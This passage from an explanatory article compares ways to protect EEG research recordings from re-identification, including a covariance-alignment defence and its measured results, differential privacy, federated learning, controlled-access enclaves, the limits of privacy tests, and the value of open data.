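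The first step moves each person's centre towards the average centre. With one electrode, this means scaling the signal. If a person's signal has an average variance of 4 and the group's is 9, multiplying the signal by √9/√4 = 1.5 makes them match. With many electrodes, the multiplier becomes a matrix, *W* = *L*(group) × *L*(person)⁻¹, where *L* is a matrix version of the square root. The next step stretches or shrinks the spread of the person's trials around the centre in each direction, to bring it closer to the group's. The software then changes each trial's signal to have the new covariance, so other researchers can use it like any other EEG.

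Neither step works well alone. Without the second, attackers still identified the person in 38% of trials among nine people and 63% among 54. Two optional steps, which repeat the first for the middle of the frequency band and then correct the result, made less than a percentage point of difference. The researchers fitted the defence to each person's first session and applied it unchanged to the second session, so the laboratory has to know whose recording it is protecting.

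The attackers trained on protected data from the first session and tried to identify people in the second. The table shows the share of single trials they identified correctly. The first row shows the best of five attackers that use covariance.

| What the attacker uses | 9 people (chance 11.1%) | 54 people (chance 1.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 90.8% → 15.6% | 90.8% → 9.9% |
| Signal strength at each electrode | 84.3% → 72.7% | 69.0% → 33.6% |
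| The signal itself, with a neural network | 94.4% → 83.3% | 79.1% → 38.1% |

The defence worked very well against the attackers it was designed for. Pooling all of a person's trials from a session had identified everyone in the smaller dataset, but with the defence in place it did at most two points better than chance. Attackers that analysed the signal in other ways still identified most of the nine people in the smaller dataset and over a third of the 54 in the larger one. Muhaimin and Nagarajan say that the defence isn't universal anonymisation, and that a defence whose strength people overestimate would be worse than none.

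The data became moderately less useful for its intended purpose, decoding imagined movement. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 64.9% in the smaller dataset, where guessing gives 25%, and from 65.1% to 63.0% in the larger one, where guessing gives 50%. In both datasets, the decoder lost about a seventh of its advantage over guessing.

They also reproduced a 2023 defence by Lubin Meng and colleagues, which adds a small disturbance to each person's signal to mislead a neural network. It cut one network's identification accuracy from 68.7% to 8.5%, but the best covariance attacker still reached 90.8%. Each defence stopped the attackers that the other let through. Combining them is an obvious next step, but nobody yet knows whether one release can be protected against both kinds of attacker.

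### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds against every attacker, including future ones. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

No result becomes much more likely because a particular person took part. With ε = 0.1, the probability of any result changes by at most about 10%.

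The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the result. Suppose a clinic publishes the average daily step count of 1,000 patients and caps each count at 30,000. One patient can change the average by at most 30 steps, so with ε = 1 the clinic adds noise of about 30 steps, which hardly affects the average. To publish one patient's count with the same guarantee, it would have to add noise of about 30,000 steps, which would make the number useless.

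When Muhaimin and Nagarajan added differentially private noise to the covariance of each trial, the decoder's accuracy fell to between 29% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. The noise had to be large enough to hide a possible change of 44 in numbers that were typically around 1/22. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to publishing averages, or to training a model on many people's data, than to sharing individual recordings.

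### Keeping the recordings in place

In federated learning, recordings stay on the devices or in the hospitals that made them. A company sends a model to each phone, the phone trains it on its owner's recordings, and only the changes to the model go back. The company averages the changes and repeats the process. This leaves no central archive for a thief to steal or a company to reuse. But faulty data is harder to find because nobody can look at the recordings, and each new research question requires another round of training.

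Federated learning protects recordings only during training. Gomasta and colleagues point out that someone can still infer sensitive facts from the summaries or embeddings a device sends afterwards. An attacker can also work out from the finished model whose data trained it, as in the membership attacks on small EEG models, unless the company adds differential privacy.

Another option is to share real recordings with fewer people. Hallaj and colleagues describe two ways to do this. With controlled access, a committee reviews each application, and approved researchers get the data, often under a contract. UK Biobank works roughly this way. With an enclave, researchers analyse the data inside a secure computer system and can't take a copy out. The US health study All of Us uses this approach.

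An enclave leaves the recordings unchanged, which keeps their full scientific value, and lets the host see what people do with them. But it depends on the host's security and judgement. Hallaj and colleagues also warn that committees can delay research, charge fees and exclude people without a recognised institution, and that access may end if the committee stops working.

### What a successful test does not cover

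Mehlman and Narayanan justify SAFE with a limit called Fano's inequality. If a released recording carries *I* bits of information about which of *N* equally likely people it came from, no attacker can identify the person correctly more often than (*I* + 1)/log₂*N*. With one bit and 100 people, the limit is 2/6.64, or about 30%. This would be a guarantee, but nobody can measure *I* for EEG. Researchers can only train an attacker and see how well it does, which gives only a minimum for *I*, because a better attacker may extract more information.

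A low identification score therefore means only that the attackers tested failed to identify the people tested. The defender has to publish first, and attackers can then study the release for years with newer models. A useful test would at least train new attackers on the protected data, let them run the defence themselves, give them a recording from another day and include attack methods that the defence wasn't built to stop. None of the tests of EEG defences described here did all four.

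Hiding identity also doesn't hide disease. SAFE made it much harder to tell who had made a recording, but a model could still distinguish people with alcoholism from others 64.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% before. SAFE keeps this difference deliberately, because the recordings would be useless for studying alcoholism without it. But anyone who links a recording to a name in another way, for example through a leaked key or the patient's age and postcode, can infer the illness about as well as before.

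### The case for open data

Refusing to share recordings also holds back medical research. Hallaj and colleagues credit widely shared genomic data with rapid advances in cancer research, and shared data with a faster understanding of COVID-19. Fraunhofer IDMT expects shared EEG to help detect neurodegenerative diseases early. Sharing also helps researchers correct mistakes. By downloading the same datasets and repeating the tests, they discovered that many published EEG detectors had been recognising patients or film clips rather than what they were meant to detect. Keeping those recordings private would have protected the volunteers a little but left doctors with detectors that don't work.

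There is much less evidence of harm from open research data. Hallaj and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an outsider would re-identify participants, and think breaches at hospitals and insurers are a greater risk. The published attacks on EEG and heartbeat data did not uncover participants' names, but a real attacker would have little reason to publish, and the participants might never find out.

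Different datasets can be released in different ways. Daily step totals from thousands of people, without demographic details, are probably safe to post openly. Raw EEG from a small psychiatric clinic is a poor candidate for open release, because the patients' diagnoses are sensitive, the group is small enough to search, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. An enclave would suit it better, even though research would be slower. For the many recordings in between, a laboratory could publish a protected version for exploring ideas and let approved researchers check their findings on the originals.
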